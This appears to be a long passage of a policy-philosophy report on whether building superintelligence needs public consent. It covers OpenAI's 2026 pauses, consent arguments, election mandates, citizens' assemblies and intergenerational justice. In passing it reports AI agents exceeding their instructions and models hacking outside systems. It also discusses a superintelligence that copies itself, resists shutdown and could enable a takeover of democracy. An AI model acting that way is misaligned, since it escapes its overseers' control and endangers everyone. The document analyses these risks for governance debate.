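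Public opinion probably wasn't the main cause of OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, so it can't explain their timing. Both pauses came soon after failures at OpenAI, and the August one came before Coxon's resignation and the surge of attention that followed. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown even though Meta faced the same public opinion, but Meta hadn't had the same incident.

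The public may still have influenced how OpenAI reacted. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that, after resignations, viral warnings and security disclosures, Altman talked to staff about a joint pause with rival companies. A company that expects anger, lawsuits and new laws has more reason to respond visibly to an accident. OpenAI's stated reasons can't show whether public pressure mattered, since few companies would admit to pausing for the sake of their image. A pause may also have had a commercial benefit. Pausing training can free chips for customers, and in September OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

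Separating these causes would require a similar accident that the public never heard about. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The comparison is imperfect because warnings are not accidents, but the report suggests that private concern was not enough to make the company slow down.

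A pause by one company could have a larger effect if others copied it. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a developer stop frontier training on its own terms, move researchers to safety and products, and resume if the pause doesn't lead others to pause, which limits what it would lose by going first. OpenAI's September pause didn't test this idea, because OpenAI made resuming depend on its own safeguards, not on its rivals' actions. A company following Irving's plan would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were pausing too, and would lose ground to them every week if they weren't.

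## Whether AI development needs public consent

OpenAI's executives decided when to stop training their most advanced models in September 2026 and when to resume, and voters had no part in either decision. Polls, elections and laws are evidence of whether voters could have forced the company to stop. They can't show whether the company needed the public's permission to continue, because that depends on what makes a decision legitimate.

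### Legitimacy and popularity

People use the word "legitimate" in two senses. An authority or decision has descriptive legitimacy if people accept it as rightful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used the word this way, and traced acceptance to tradition, a ruler's charisma or trust in the law. An authority or decision has normative legitimacy if it is rightful, whether or not people accept it. A dictator whose subjects all believe his propaganda has descriptive legitimacy but may have no normative legitimacy.

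Whether a law is popular is a separate question from whether it is legitimate or just. Suppose a parliament raises the fuel tax by a proper vote, and most people dislike the tax but accept that parliament had the right to impose it. Most political philosophers would agree. But a law forbidding members of a small religion to own land would be unjust even if 80% of voters supported it. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that even a democratic majority has no authority to take away basic rights, because the reasons for counting everyone's vote are also reasons for protecting everyone.

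Companies can also lawfully sell things that most people dislike. A publisher doesn't need a majority's permission to print a trashy newspaper, since anyone who hates it can leave it on the shelf. Many complaints about AI products are likewise about things people can choose not to use, so a poll showing that most people dislike AI doesn't make its development illegitimate. Critics who think it is illegitimate have to explain how AI differs from the newspaper.

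### The consent argument

Their usual explanation is that nobody can leave the risks of AI on the shelf. The argument goes as follows.

Claim 1: AI developers impose a serious risk on everyone.

Claim 2: Nobody may impose such a risk without the consent of the people who bear it.

Claim 3: Those people have not consented.

Conclusion: AI development is illegitimate.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* angrily asks readers to imagine a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to arrest its executives, yet AI executives say similar things about their own work and carry on.

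One critic of Claim 1, O'Sullivan, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that warnings about superintelligence help the companies that issue them by attracting investment and making their leaders look like indispensable guardians. He adds that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. But a warning can be both self-serving and true, and some of the people giving it have left the industry. The point about missed dates is also weaker now that AI has advanced, and the Hugging Face incident was a small example of AI agents going beyond their instructions. Even an unlikely risk can be serious. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Claim 1 is therefore plausible for superintelligence, though not for translation software.

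Claim 2 is false as it stands, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the examples of driving to work, when the brakes might fail, and using an electric appliance, which might start a fire. If people had a right not to bear any risk, nobody could do either. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. One is that imposing a risk violates a right only if the risk is large enough. The other is that the right is not absolute, so people may sometimes impose a risk for a good reason and perhaps owe compensation if harm results.

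Neither a risk threshold nor compensation does much to justify building superintelligence. A driver's chance of killing any particular pedestrian on a trip is far below one in a million, so a sensible threshold could allow driving and still rule out a 1% chance of killing everyone. Compensation would be impossible after an extinction because no one would be left to receive it.

However, a rule requiring every individual's consent would let one person veto a project that 8 billion others wanted. The rule could also forbid halting AI. If AI would have found cures sooner, some patients would die because of the halt, and they wouldn't have consented to that. Failing to save someone is usually less bad than killing them, but it is bad enough that a rule of unanimous consent can't be right. A better version of Claim 2 is that nobody may impose a grave risk on the whole public unless a fair public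 procedure has authorized it.

Philosophers' ideas about consent to government changed in a similar way. John Locke held in the 17th century that nobody can be subjected to political power without consenting. David Hume objected that almost every state began in violence, so hardly anyone had consented to their government. Immanuel Kant replaced actual consent with a test of whether everyone could have consented, while Jean-Jacques Rousseau required citizens to take part in justifying the laws.

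A test like Kant's doesn't settle the case of AI. A 70-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a 1% risk of human extinction for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy parent of small children might reasonably refuse. When reasonable people would give different answers, someone has to ask them and count the answers, which is closer to Rousseau's view.

Claim 3 is true in the sense that no public vote or law has specifically authorized anyone to build superintelligence. But this lack of consent doesn't necessarily mean that people have refused. About half of Americans reject the idea that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, so the surveys don't support Truthdig's view that the public would probably end the whole endeavor if it could vote. Voters might well authorize frontier AI under safety rules but reject superintelligence.

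### Objections and replies

Inventors have rarely needed majority approval, and nobody voted on the printing press or the telephone. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against a kind of democracy in which the majority forces its values on everyone else. Christians, for instance, may not force other people to go to church. This argument strongly supports letting adults use chatbots that their neighbors disapprove of, but it gives less support to letting a company endanger those neighbors. Even John Stuart Mill, who famously defended individual liberty, allowed society to restrict actions that harm others. Governments already require permission for reactors and airliners.

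Another objection is that people consent to AI by using it, much as Locke thought people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. But consent normally requires a way to refuse, and people who cancel an AI subscription, or never had one, still face the same risk from superintelligence. Some people also use AI only because their employer requires it.

Using a product is also different from accepting the project behind it. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues note in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* that American parents in the 1950s could buy their children an atomic energy kit containing uranium. Buying one did not mean agreeing to the nuclear arms race. Similarly, a person can want AI to help with a spreadsheet without wanting the company to build superintelligence. Heavy use is good evidence that people value the products. Users are also partly involved in the larger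 project, since subscriptions help pay for the next model, but they were never asked about its aim.

Another objection is that voters know too little. Some philosophers defend epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, and few voters could explain how an AI model is trained. The Condorcet jury theorem offers one answer. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the right one of two options, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and larger groups do better. With a 60% chance each, three voters reach the right answer by majority about 65% of the time and 101 voters about 98% of the time. But if each voter has a 40% chance, 101 voters get it right only about 2% of the time. Voters who follow the same news also make the same mistakes, so their judgments aren't independent. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust a majority on a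 subject as unfamiliar as AI.

It would be better to divide decisions about AI between the public and experts. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, proposes that residents should decide on objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and that experts should work within those limits. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model escapes its developer's control, but whether a 1% chance is worth taking for faster medical research is a value judgment, and the engineer may own shares in the company. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, goes further, arguing that even competent rule by AI would deprive a people of the chance to achieve something morally good together.

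The most serious objection is that elected governments already permit AI development. AI companies break no law by training larger models. Members of Congress know what the companies are doing and could forbid it. If a fair procedure makes a decision legitimate, the objector can say that such a procedure exists and that AI remains legal under it.

Congress has never decided that companies may build superintelligence, and it has mostly failed to decide anything about frontier AI. Suppose Congress had never passed a law on nuclear reactors and a company built one in the middle of Chicago. The company could say it was acting legally, but its neighbors would hardly agree that the government had consented on their behalf.

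Voters also have difficulty judging the permission that the executive branch gives. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes an order, signed by President Trump on June 2, 2026, under which companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain frontier models. The National Security Agency picks the models through a classified process, and officials circulated the detailed rules privately among a handful of companies. A law that openly allowed superintelligence under stated conditions would answer the consent argument much better, at least for Americans.

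Finally, good results might justify AI development even without consent. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought a law's legitimacy depended on whether it made citizens happier. If AI cures most diseases, future generations may find the demand for a vote absurd. But people have to decide before they know the result. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger has done wrong even if no bullet fires. The expected result could justify the gamble, but people disagree about what to expect. Rawls objected that only those who stand to gain would accept the utilitarian argument, and in this case everyone might lose.

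The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether an undemocratic decision could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for what to do is robust, and democracy is failing to act. AI companies might say that disease is such a threat. Campaigners against AI could say the same about AI and use the argument to impose a halt that most voters opposed, but the evidence isn't robust enough to support either case.

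The consent argument is quite convincing for superintelligence if the risk is as large as some developers say, because no public body has openly authorized that risk. It doesn't show that all AI development is illegitimate.

### Why a national vote would not be enough

If every American voted in a referendum to build superintelligence, about 96% of the people at risk would still have had no say. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, use Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* to illustrate this problem. In the novel, a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which improves the weather in some countries and worsens it in others. Even if American voters supported him, people abroad would have no democratic way to object.

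The all-affected principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. It goes back to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Goodin prefers a very broad version, which includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This avoids circularity, since who is affected can depend on what is decided. If a country decides to build superintelligence, for example, foreigners are affected, and if it decides against, they may not be. The electorate has to be chosen before the decision is made, so it has to include everyone whom any of the options would affect.

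Goodin accepts that this leads to a worldwide electorate for every decision. He thinks including unaffected people does no harm, because if people vote on their interests, those with none at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. He concedes that a global democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable in the world as it is. Future generations have interests too but can't vote, so he wants legal limits on what present majorities may do to them.

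The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best one available but saw that it could have strange implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* finds Goodin's reading the only coherent one, but objects that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates, because it places everyone in every electorate.

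A rival view gives a vote only to people who are subject to the law in question, so foreigners, who don't have to obey American AI law, have no claim to vote on it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that this view has serious difficulties of its own and needs the all-affected principle as a supplement. Superintelligence illustrates why, since a law that allows a company to endanger people in Kenya matters to them whether or not they have to obey it.

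The principle doesn't have to mean a world election. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* treats it as a guide to who deserves inclusion, based on people's essential interests, rather than as a plan for organizing politics. A treaty among most governments would come closer to satisfying it than a vote in one country, but it would still fall short because some of those governments, including China's, don't answer to voters.

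A national vote to halt AI is easier to defend than a national vote to go ahead. A halt might deprive people in other countries of products they would have liked, but they have a stronger claim not to be killed by another country's technology than to be supplied with it. American voters can therefore choose a halt without asking the rest of the world, but they can't accept the risk of going ahead on its behalf.

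### The dispute over democratizing AI

Lazar and Pascal apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), calling it self-evidently undemocratic for a few companies to pursue something so transformative on their own authority. They argue that safety rules aren't enough, because the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all. If the public said yes, they would still want democratic oversight and a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones, since investors with billions at stake would otherwise set the agenda. They also fear that even a safe AGI could end democracy, because people would gradually let it choose society's priorities.

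Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections: AI doesn't need the kind of legitimation that participation would provide; existing institutions already govern it; participation uses up resources, which leads to injustice; participation is morally short-sighted and creates oversights of its own; and it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that people complain about. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

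His first objection is strong for ordinary software but weak for superintelligence. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that private power can also need legitimation when it shapes people's careers, finances or liberty, though not necessarily by the methods states use. The need is clearer when everyone's life is at risk. His second objection assumes that existing institutions do their job, but the United States still has no federal law on frontier AI for an agency to carry out.

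A more practical problem is that participation takes time. If the public had to approve every change to a chatbot, the people with the most free time would end up deciding. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks but argue that eight common objections to it rest on misconceptions.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Lazar and Pascal mainly demand one very large decision, which a legislature could make. An accountable agency of the kind Himmelreich favors could then enforce it without thousands of public meetings.

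*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a six-level scale for measuring how much power a company or government has handed over. Two of its authors worked at Meta.

| Level | Role of the democratic process |
|---|---|
| L0 | None, because the company decides alone |
| L1 | It gives advice when the company asks for it |
| L2 | It writes a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes it under rules set in advance |
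| L3 | It makes a binding decision |
| L4 | It starts automatically when a set condition is met, and its decision is binding |
| L5 | It also controls when and how such decisions take place |

They don't think every decision belongs at L5. The case for giving up power is stronger, they write, when a decision burdens outsiders, when those outsiders can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the trouble. Building superintelligence meets all three conditions, while a choice like the color of a chatbot's buttons meets none.

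### What company forums decided

AI companies have asked the public for its views several times. The table shows four of the best-known efforts.

| Forum | Who took part | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality | Meta collected their opinions |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 10 teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to gather public views on AI | Advice only |
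| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | A research model, and one clause in a later product |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should behave | Advice only |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's project and Meta's forums on AI at L1. Anthropic was free to use as many of the public's principles as it liked. It could have reached L2 by setting rules in advance for how it would edit the principles and when it could reject them.

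The participants had little help with a difficult task. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, points to principles on Anthropic's list such as "AI should be more convenient" and blames the organizers for not explaining enough about the exercise's purpose or the technology's limits. The OpenAI teams were designing procedures, so they didn't speak for the public. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, interviewed some of them and found that they shared the assumption that the aim was to extract abstract principles, backed by consensus, for a single model. Someone who objected to the model's existence had no obvious place in such a process.

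In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore, who advised OpenAI's program, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. A small internal team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model itself. In 2025, Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The sample was very large but left out everyone who avoids Claude, including many of the people most opposed to AI.

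Even a binding forum depends on the company that created it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, can overrule Meta on individual posts but only advise it on policy. Stanger writes that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting or warning the board.

None of the four forums asked whether the company should build more capable AI. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control because a company that invites input still decides which questions to ask. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participation organized by private companies can't replace democratic politics on matters of significant public concern. The forums may well have made chatbots better, but they can't supply the consent that the argument about risk requires.

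### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to study a question and make recommendations. A deliberative poll similarly brings together a random sample. In 2024, after a wave of scams using AI-made fakes, Taiwan's digital ministry recruited 447 people by text message to discuss online what platforms should do about them. Forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work was a popular idea, but support fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the tradeoffs. Nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-made content. According to Stanger, the government used the results in an anti-fraud law within months.

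Taiwan's assembly had more effect than the company forums because a government with the power to legislate had called it. The assembly's members had no authority of their own, since nobody had elected them and the other 23 million people in Taiwan had not chosen to be bound by their decisions. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, but voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum.

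Landemore wants to use assemblies for AI worldwide. She would begin with a quick consultation through chatbots, because they reach more people than any government. Online discussions among people would follow, then local and national assemblies leading to a global one, with referendums where possible. One of her opening questions is what people want AI to do for them, "if anything", which lets opponents answer that they want nothing from it.

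She admits that the quick consultation would be unrepresentative and that the AI models summarizing it have unusual values. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own future. The resulting global constitution would have no legal force, though she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. That may be too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away. A national government could act sooner by holding an assembly on whether anyone should build superintelligence and promising a legislative vote on its recommendations.

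## Election mandates and power over future AI

A citizens' assembly could ask the public about superintelligence, but some people think voters have already given instructions on AI. Haven (2026) writes in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* that a majority took a stand in November against the technology industry, data centers and monopoly power. A mandate is authority to carry out a particular policy that election winners claim voters gave them. People have long disputed whether elections can give such authority, and AI makes the question harder because the policy may concern powers that don't exist yet.

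### What an election tells the winner

Robert Dahl thought most claims to a mandate were myths. Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, traces the idea to Andrew Jackson, who vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832 and treated his reelection that year as approval. Dahl breaks the theory into four claims:

1. An election gives the winner legal authority.
2. It reveals which candidate the most voters preferred.
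3. It reveals that a majority preferred the winner because of his policies and want him to carry them out.
4. The president's policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees.

Dahl accepts the first two. The fourth depends on the third, which a vote count can't establish because ballots don't record reasons.

He takes his stricter conditions from another political scientist, Stanley Kelley. For a mandate to exist, the message from voters has to be specific enough to follow, their views have to be stable, and more than a bare majority has to agree. Few elections come close to meeting these conditions. When Ronald Reagan won in 1980, his running mate announced a mandate for peace, freedom, prosperity and hope, but Reagan had received only 50.9% of the vote. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 won landslides, and large majorities of the voters who cared about some of their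 main policies supported them. Yet no more than 21% of people surveyed gave any one of those policies as a reason for liking the candidate or his party.

Kelley thought good surveys could reveal why people voted as they did. Dahl agrees that this is possible in principle, but the analysis is complicated and comes too late, because politicians usually announce their mandates the morning after the election. The first systematic survey study of a presidential election was made in 1940 and published in 1948.

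Dahl also denies that congressional majorities have mandates. In his view, winning an election gives a politician the right and the opportunity to try to get a policy adopted by constitutional means. Democrats therefore don't need a mandate to pass an AI law, and President Trump doesn't need one to veto it.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

Even if everyone votes purely on policy, a party can win when most voters disagree with it on every issue. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, credits the idea to Moisey Ostrogorski, who criticized party government in 1902.

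Suppose five voters choose between parties X and Y, which disagree about AI, taxes and health care. The voters care equally about all three issues, and each votes for the party they agree with on at least two. The table shows which party each voter agrees with on each issue.

| Voter | AI | Taxes | Health care | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | X | X | Y | X |
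| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

X wins the election by three votes to two, although on each issue three of the five voters prefer Y's position. Each of X's supporters dislikes a different one of its policies, and voters 4 and 5 dislike all of them. X would therefore be wrong to claim a mandate for its policy on AI, taxes, or health care.

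If X wins by a large enough margin, it can't be in the minority on every issue. Everyone who votes for X agrees with it on at least two of the three issues. If X gets 75% of the vote, its positions therefore have at least 50% support on average (two thirds of 75%), so it can't be in the minority on all three. But American parties don't win national elections by that much, and the required vote share rises with the number of issues. With 13 issues, as in Alex Bores's poll, a person could vote for X while agreeing with it on only seven, so X would need about 93% of the vote.

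The example assumes that voters weigh the issues equally. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) notes that they rarely do. Unequal weights make an election result even less informative about what voters think of a minor issue. If everyone voted on taxes alone, the winner's AI policy could have the support of all the voters or none of them.

### The claims about November 2026

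Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, cites the local votes on data centers and the exit polls in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) and finds it "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won." Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also took a "clear message" from the election in favor of rules for AI and data centers.

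People disagree about what message voters sent, which suggests that it was unclear. Trahan wants outside evaluators inside the largest AI companies, reports of near misses, and government power to pause models. Haven wants Congress to protect rights and jobs as well as safety, and to take power back from the industry. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, thinks Democrats won a strong mandate "*against* something", which includes data centers, billionaires buying elections, and AI that might take people's jobs or kill them. He warns that Congress spent years being angry at social media companies and passed almost nothing, partly because nobody agreed on what "safe" meant. An instruction to oppose something fails Kelley's first condition because many different laws would satisfy the instruction.

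The size of the Democrats' victory does little to show whether voters gave them a mandate on AI. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, or 60% of the House. But a party's share of seats can be much larger than its share of votes. Few voters in exit polls named AI as the main reason for their vote, and Hashim thinks it decided only certain local races and ballot measures. He adds that the people voters elected will still decide what happens to AI, which is close to Dahl's view.

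A result in California also counts against Haven's reading. On the morning after the election, voters there seemed to have rejected a 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, according to Curi. Technology executives had paid for much of the campaign against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed it. So people in a heavily Democratic state could vote for Democrats and still reject a measure aimed at the very rich.

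Trahan is probably right that voters want AI rules, but the polls are much better evidence for this than the election is. Large majorities support safety testing in the polls, and they would presumably have supported it even if Republicans had won.

Neither party campaigned for a halt, so there was no mandate for one. There was also no mandate for superintelligence, because no major party has asked American voters to approve building it. Kelley's account of the theory includes a rule that governments should not make major innovations, except in emergencies, until voters have had a chance to consider them in an election. The rule covers governments rather than companies, but it would apply to a government that built superintelligence itself or paid a company to build it.

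### What a referendum would add

A vote on a single issue avoids Ostrogorski's paradox, because voters don't have to accept a party's other policies. Alhambra's ban on data centers, for instance, has a real mandate there. The local measures also seem to have separated the issue from party loyalty. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. But Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, was wary of treating these votes as a national mandate, since some parts of the country want the investment.

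Referendums have problems of their own. The wording could affect the result, as it does in polls, and people may use the vote to punish a politician, as some Austrians did in 1978. Several referendums at once can also produce a combination that nobody wants. In one of Grandi's examples, three voters consider three proposals. For AI, these could be to stop building data centers, to give every student a free AI tutor, and to guarantee that existing users never have to wait. Suppose the country can manage only two of the three, and each voter supports a different pair. Each proposal then passes by two votes to one, although all three voters know the country can't carry out all of them.

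### Why power over future AI is different

If Congress misreads an election and passes a bad tax law, a later Congress can repeal it. Four features of future AI make a similar mistake in AI policy harder to correct.

The power at stake may be far greater than voters had in mind. People who voted in 2026 knew about chatbots and data centers. The senators they elected will serve until January 2033, and if computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would grow 256-fold during those six years. Voters who approve of better chatbots haven't approved of a system that could run the government, even though laws often cover things their authors never imagined and courts and legislatures adapt them. Someone who lets a cousin use her bank account to pay the bills hasn't agreed to let him sell her house. A legislature could authorize AI up to a stated level of ability and require a new decision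 before anyone goes further.

Building superintelligence may also be irreversible. A city can close a data center, but nobody could recall a superintelligence that had copied itself or could prevent people from shutting it down. A ban is easier to reverse, although its harm is permanent for anyone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured.

The decision also affects people who have no vote. Under the all-affected principle foreigners should get one, but future generations can't.

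Finally, citizens may later be less able to withdraw their consent. They can normally dismiss a government they regret choosing, and much of the authority of elections comes from knowing that another will follow. John Locke argued that a legislature can't transfer its lawmaking power because the people authorized it to make laws, not to choose new lawmakers. John Stuart Mill held that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up. By the same reasoning, a majority that handed all later power to an AI company would be exceeding its own authority, even if it won the vote by a large margin.

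### Would superintelligence end liberal democracy?

There is a short argument that consent to superintelligence really would be permanent.

Claim 1: Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no person or group can defeat everyone else.

Claim 2: Whoever controls superintelligence could defeat everyone else.

Conclusion: By default, superintelligence would end liberal democracy, even if a democracy built it and it obeyed its controllers perfectly.

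Suppose a government agency builds superintelligence and the head of the project refuses to give it up. Congress could not enforce an order to hand over control, and if the president sent the army to seize the data centers, the superintelligence could defeat it. Elections might continue, but only because the head of the project allowed them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people who depend on a master's goodwill are unfree even if he never interferes with them, and on that view democracy would have ended even if elections continued.

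Claim 2 depends on what the superintelligence controls. One that runs factories and weapons is much more dangerous than one confined to a single data center that relies on other people for electricity. Outsiders might therefore have time to take control, but they would have to act early, while the head of the project could still plausibly deny planning anything.

Rival systems might also keep each other in check, since several companies are developing frontier AI. This would require many people to control AI at every stage, and each new generation to be too weak to defeat all the copies of the previous one. Slow progress would help, but if AI speeds up the building of its successors, a lead of a few months could become decisive. Spreading the most capable models widely would also make them easier to misuse, and few people could afford the computers to run them.

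A general who plans a coup needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and many may refuse. This may be why armies rarely overthrow established democracies, even though they could overthrow most governments today. Someone with a superintelligence could do without the soldiers, so the rarity of coups is weaker evidence against Claim 1 than it seems. Developers might therefore train the superintelligence to refuse orders to overthrow a democracy. The refusal would be reliable only if nobody could train it away, but then nobody could correct it if the developers had made a mistake. It might also prevent later generations from improving today's form of democracy.

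"By default" is too strong, because so much depends on how quickly AI improves and how many people control it. But the argument matters even if it is uncertain. Voters often accept a policy they have doubts about because they can change it later. Even a 10% chance of losing that ability is a serious drawback that hardly any other policy has.

Democracy could also end without a coup if, as Lazar and Pascal fear, people gradually let AI govern. Even if citizens kept a legal right to take back control, Lazar and Pascal argue that decades of research on automation give little reason to think they would use it well, because people are bad at supervising a system that they rely on and must correct only at critical moments. Voters who keep choosing government by AI because it works are arguably consenting to it, but that consent means much less if they no longer know how to govern without it.

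### Whether one generation may bind another

Thomas Jefferson raised the general problem in a 1789 letter from Paris, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, in which he held that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy what it produces without damaging it. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* describes the letter as the last in a two-year correspondence about the proposed Bill of Rights.

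Jefferson thought the dead had no rights over the earth, so a generation could bind only itself. To work out how long a generation lasts, he used French mortality tables and calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Because most of the people who had made a decision would be dead by then, he concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer would be "an act of force, and not of right."

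His example of a debt resembles the case against superintelligence. In it, the French king and his contemporaries borrow from Genoa to eat, drink and be merry. They pay no interest for 19 years, after which France must pay more than 12% a year forever, so the next generation pays for what they spent. A generation that enjoyed AI products and left its children with a system they couldn't control would be doing much the same.

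In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as debts. He argued that people who benefit from an improvement owe something for it, and that a debt incurred to repel an invasion also helps the unborn. He warned that if all laws expired together, property rights would expire with them, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over the new rules. He thought it better to assume that people accept a law if they don't object to it. Even so, he liked Jefferson's principle as a curb on "unjust or unnecessary burdens", and proposed that the burdens a generation passes on should not exceed the benefits.

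Madison's test is sensible, but nobody can weigh the benefits and harms of superintelligence for later generations in advance. It might give them cures for most diseases, or it might lead to human extinction. His idea of tacit consent also requires that people be able to object, so it works for a constitution that citizens can amend but not for a superintelligence that they can't switch off.

Lawyers call a rule "entrenched" if a later majority can't easily change it. The traditional view in Britain and the United States is that one legislature can't bind the next. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2002 that American law should drop this rule, since constitutions and long-term contracts already bind later legislatures. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport objected in 2003 that a bare majority could then protect its laws by requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal them, without having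 won two-thirds itself. They think a law should be hard to repeal only if it was equally hard to pass.

Superintelligence could become entrenched without any such law. If Congress allows a company to build it and nobody can stop it afterwards, later voters can't reverse that decision. An ordinary ban binds them much less, because they can repeal it. Jefferson warned, though, that a power of repeal isn't as good as an expiry date. Representation is unequal, factions and bribery obstruct repeal, and a repeal bill has to pass every check on new legislation. A ban could therefore outlast the majority that supported it, as Germany's ban on nuclear power did. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require governments to monitor computing so closely that later citizens would have trouble ending the surveillance.

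Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws would be far too long for AI. He worried that the voters would change, but AI may be completely different by the next election, even if the voters are the same.

### What waiting costs

People who want to delay superintelligence often argue that waiting keeps options open, since a society that waits can still build it later. This is mostly true, but people die in the meantime, and another country may build it first.

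About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of the 8 billion people alive. By this rough calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% today and safety research halves it every ten years. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by about 0.67 points, nine times as much as needed to justify the delay. Later years achieve less because less risk is left to remove, and after about 32 years, waiting another year is no longer worthwhile. But if superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths, each year of delay would have to cut the risk by 0.75 points, and even the first year wouldn't be worth it.

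All these numbers are invented, and small changes to them alter the answer. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction, so counting them strongly favors waiting. But waiting is a good way to keep options open only if most developers stop and researchers use the time to make AI safer. It achieves nothing if a less careful developer carries on.

### Voters who would disagree in twenty years

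Suppose 60% of today's voters vote to ban a technology that 60% of voters in twenty years would welcome. The later voters can repeal the ban, but they will have lost twenty years of benefits, and some people the technology would have saved will have died. A permanent ban on IVF in the 1970s might have followed this pattern.

In the reverse case, today's voters welcome the technology and allow it, but 60% of voters in twenty years would reject it. Those later voters can close a data center, but if the technology is a superintelligence that no longer obeys anyone, they have lost both whatever it damaged and the power to decide. Today's voters can't know which case they are in, so they have reason to be more careful about the mistake that later voters couldn't correct. That reason is weaker if the ban would lead to many deaths or if the technology is likely to remain under control.

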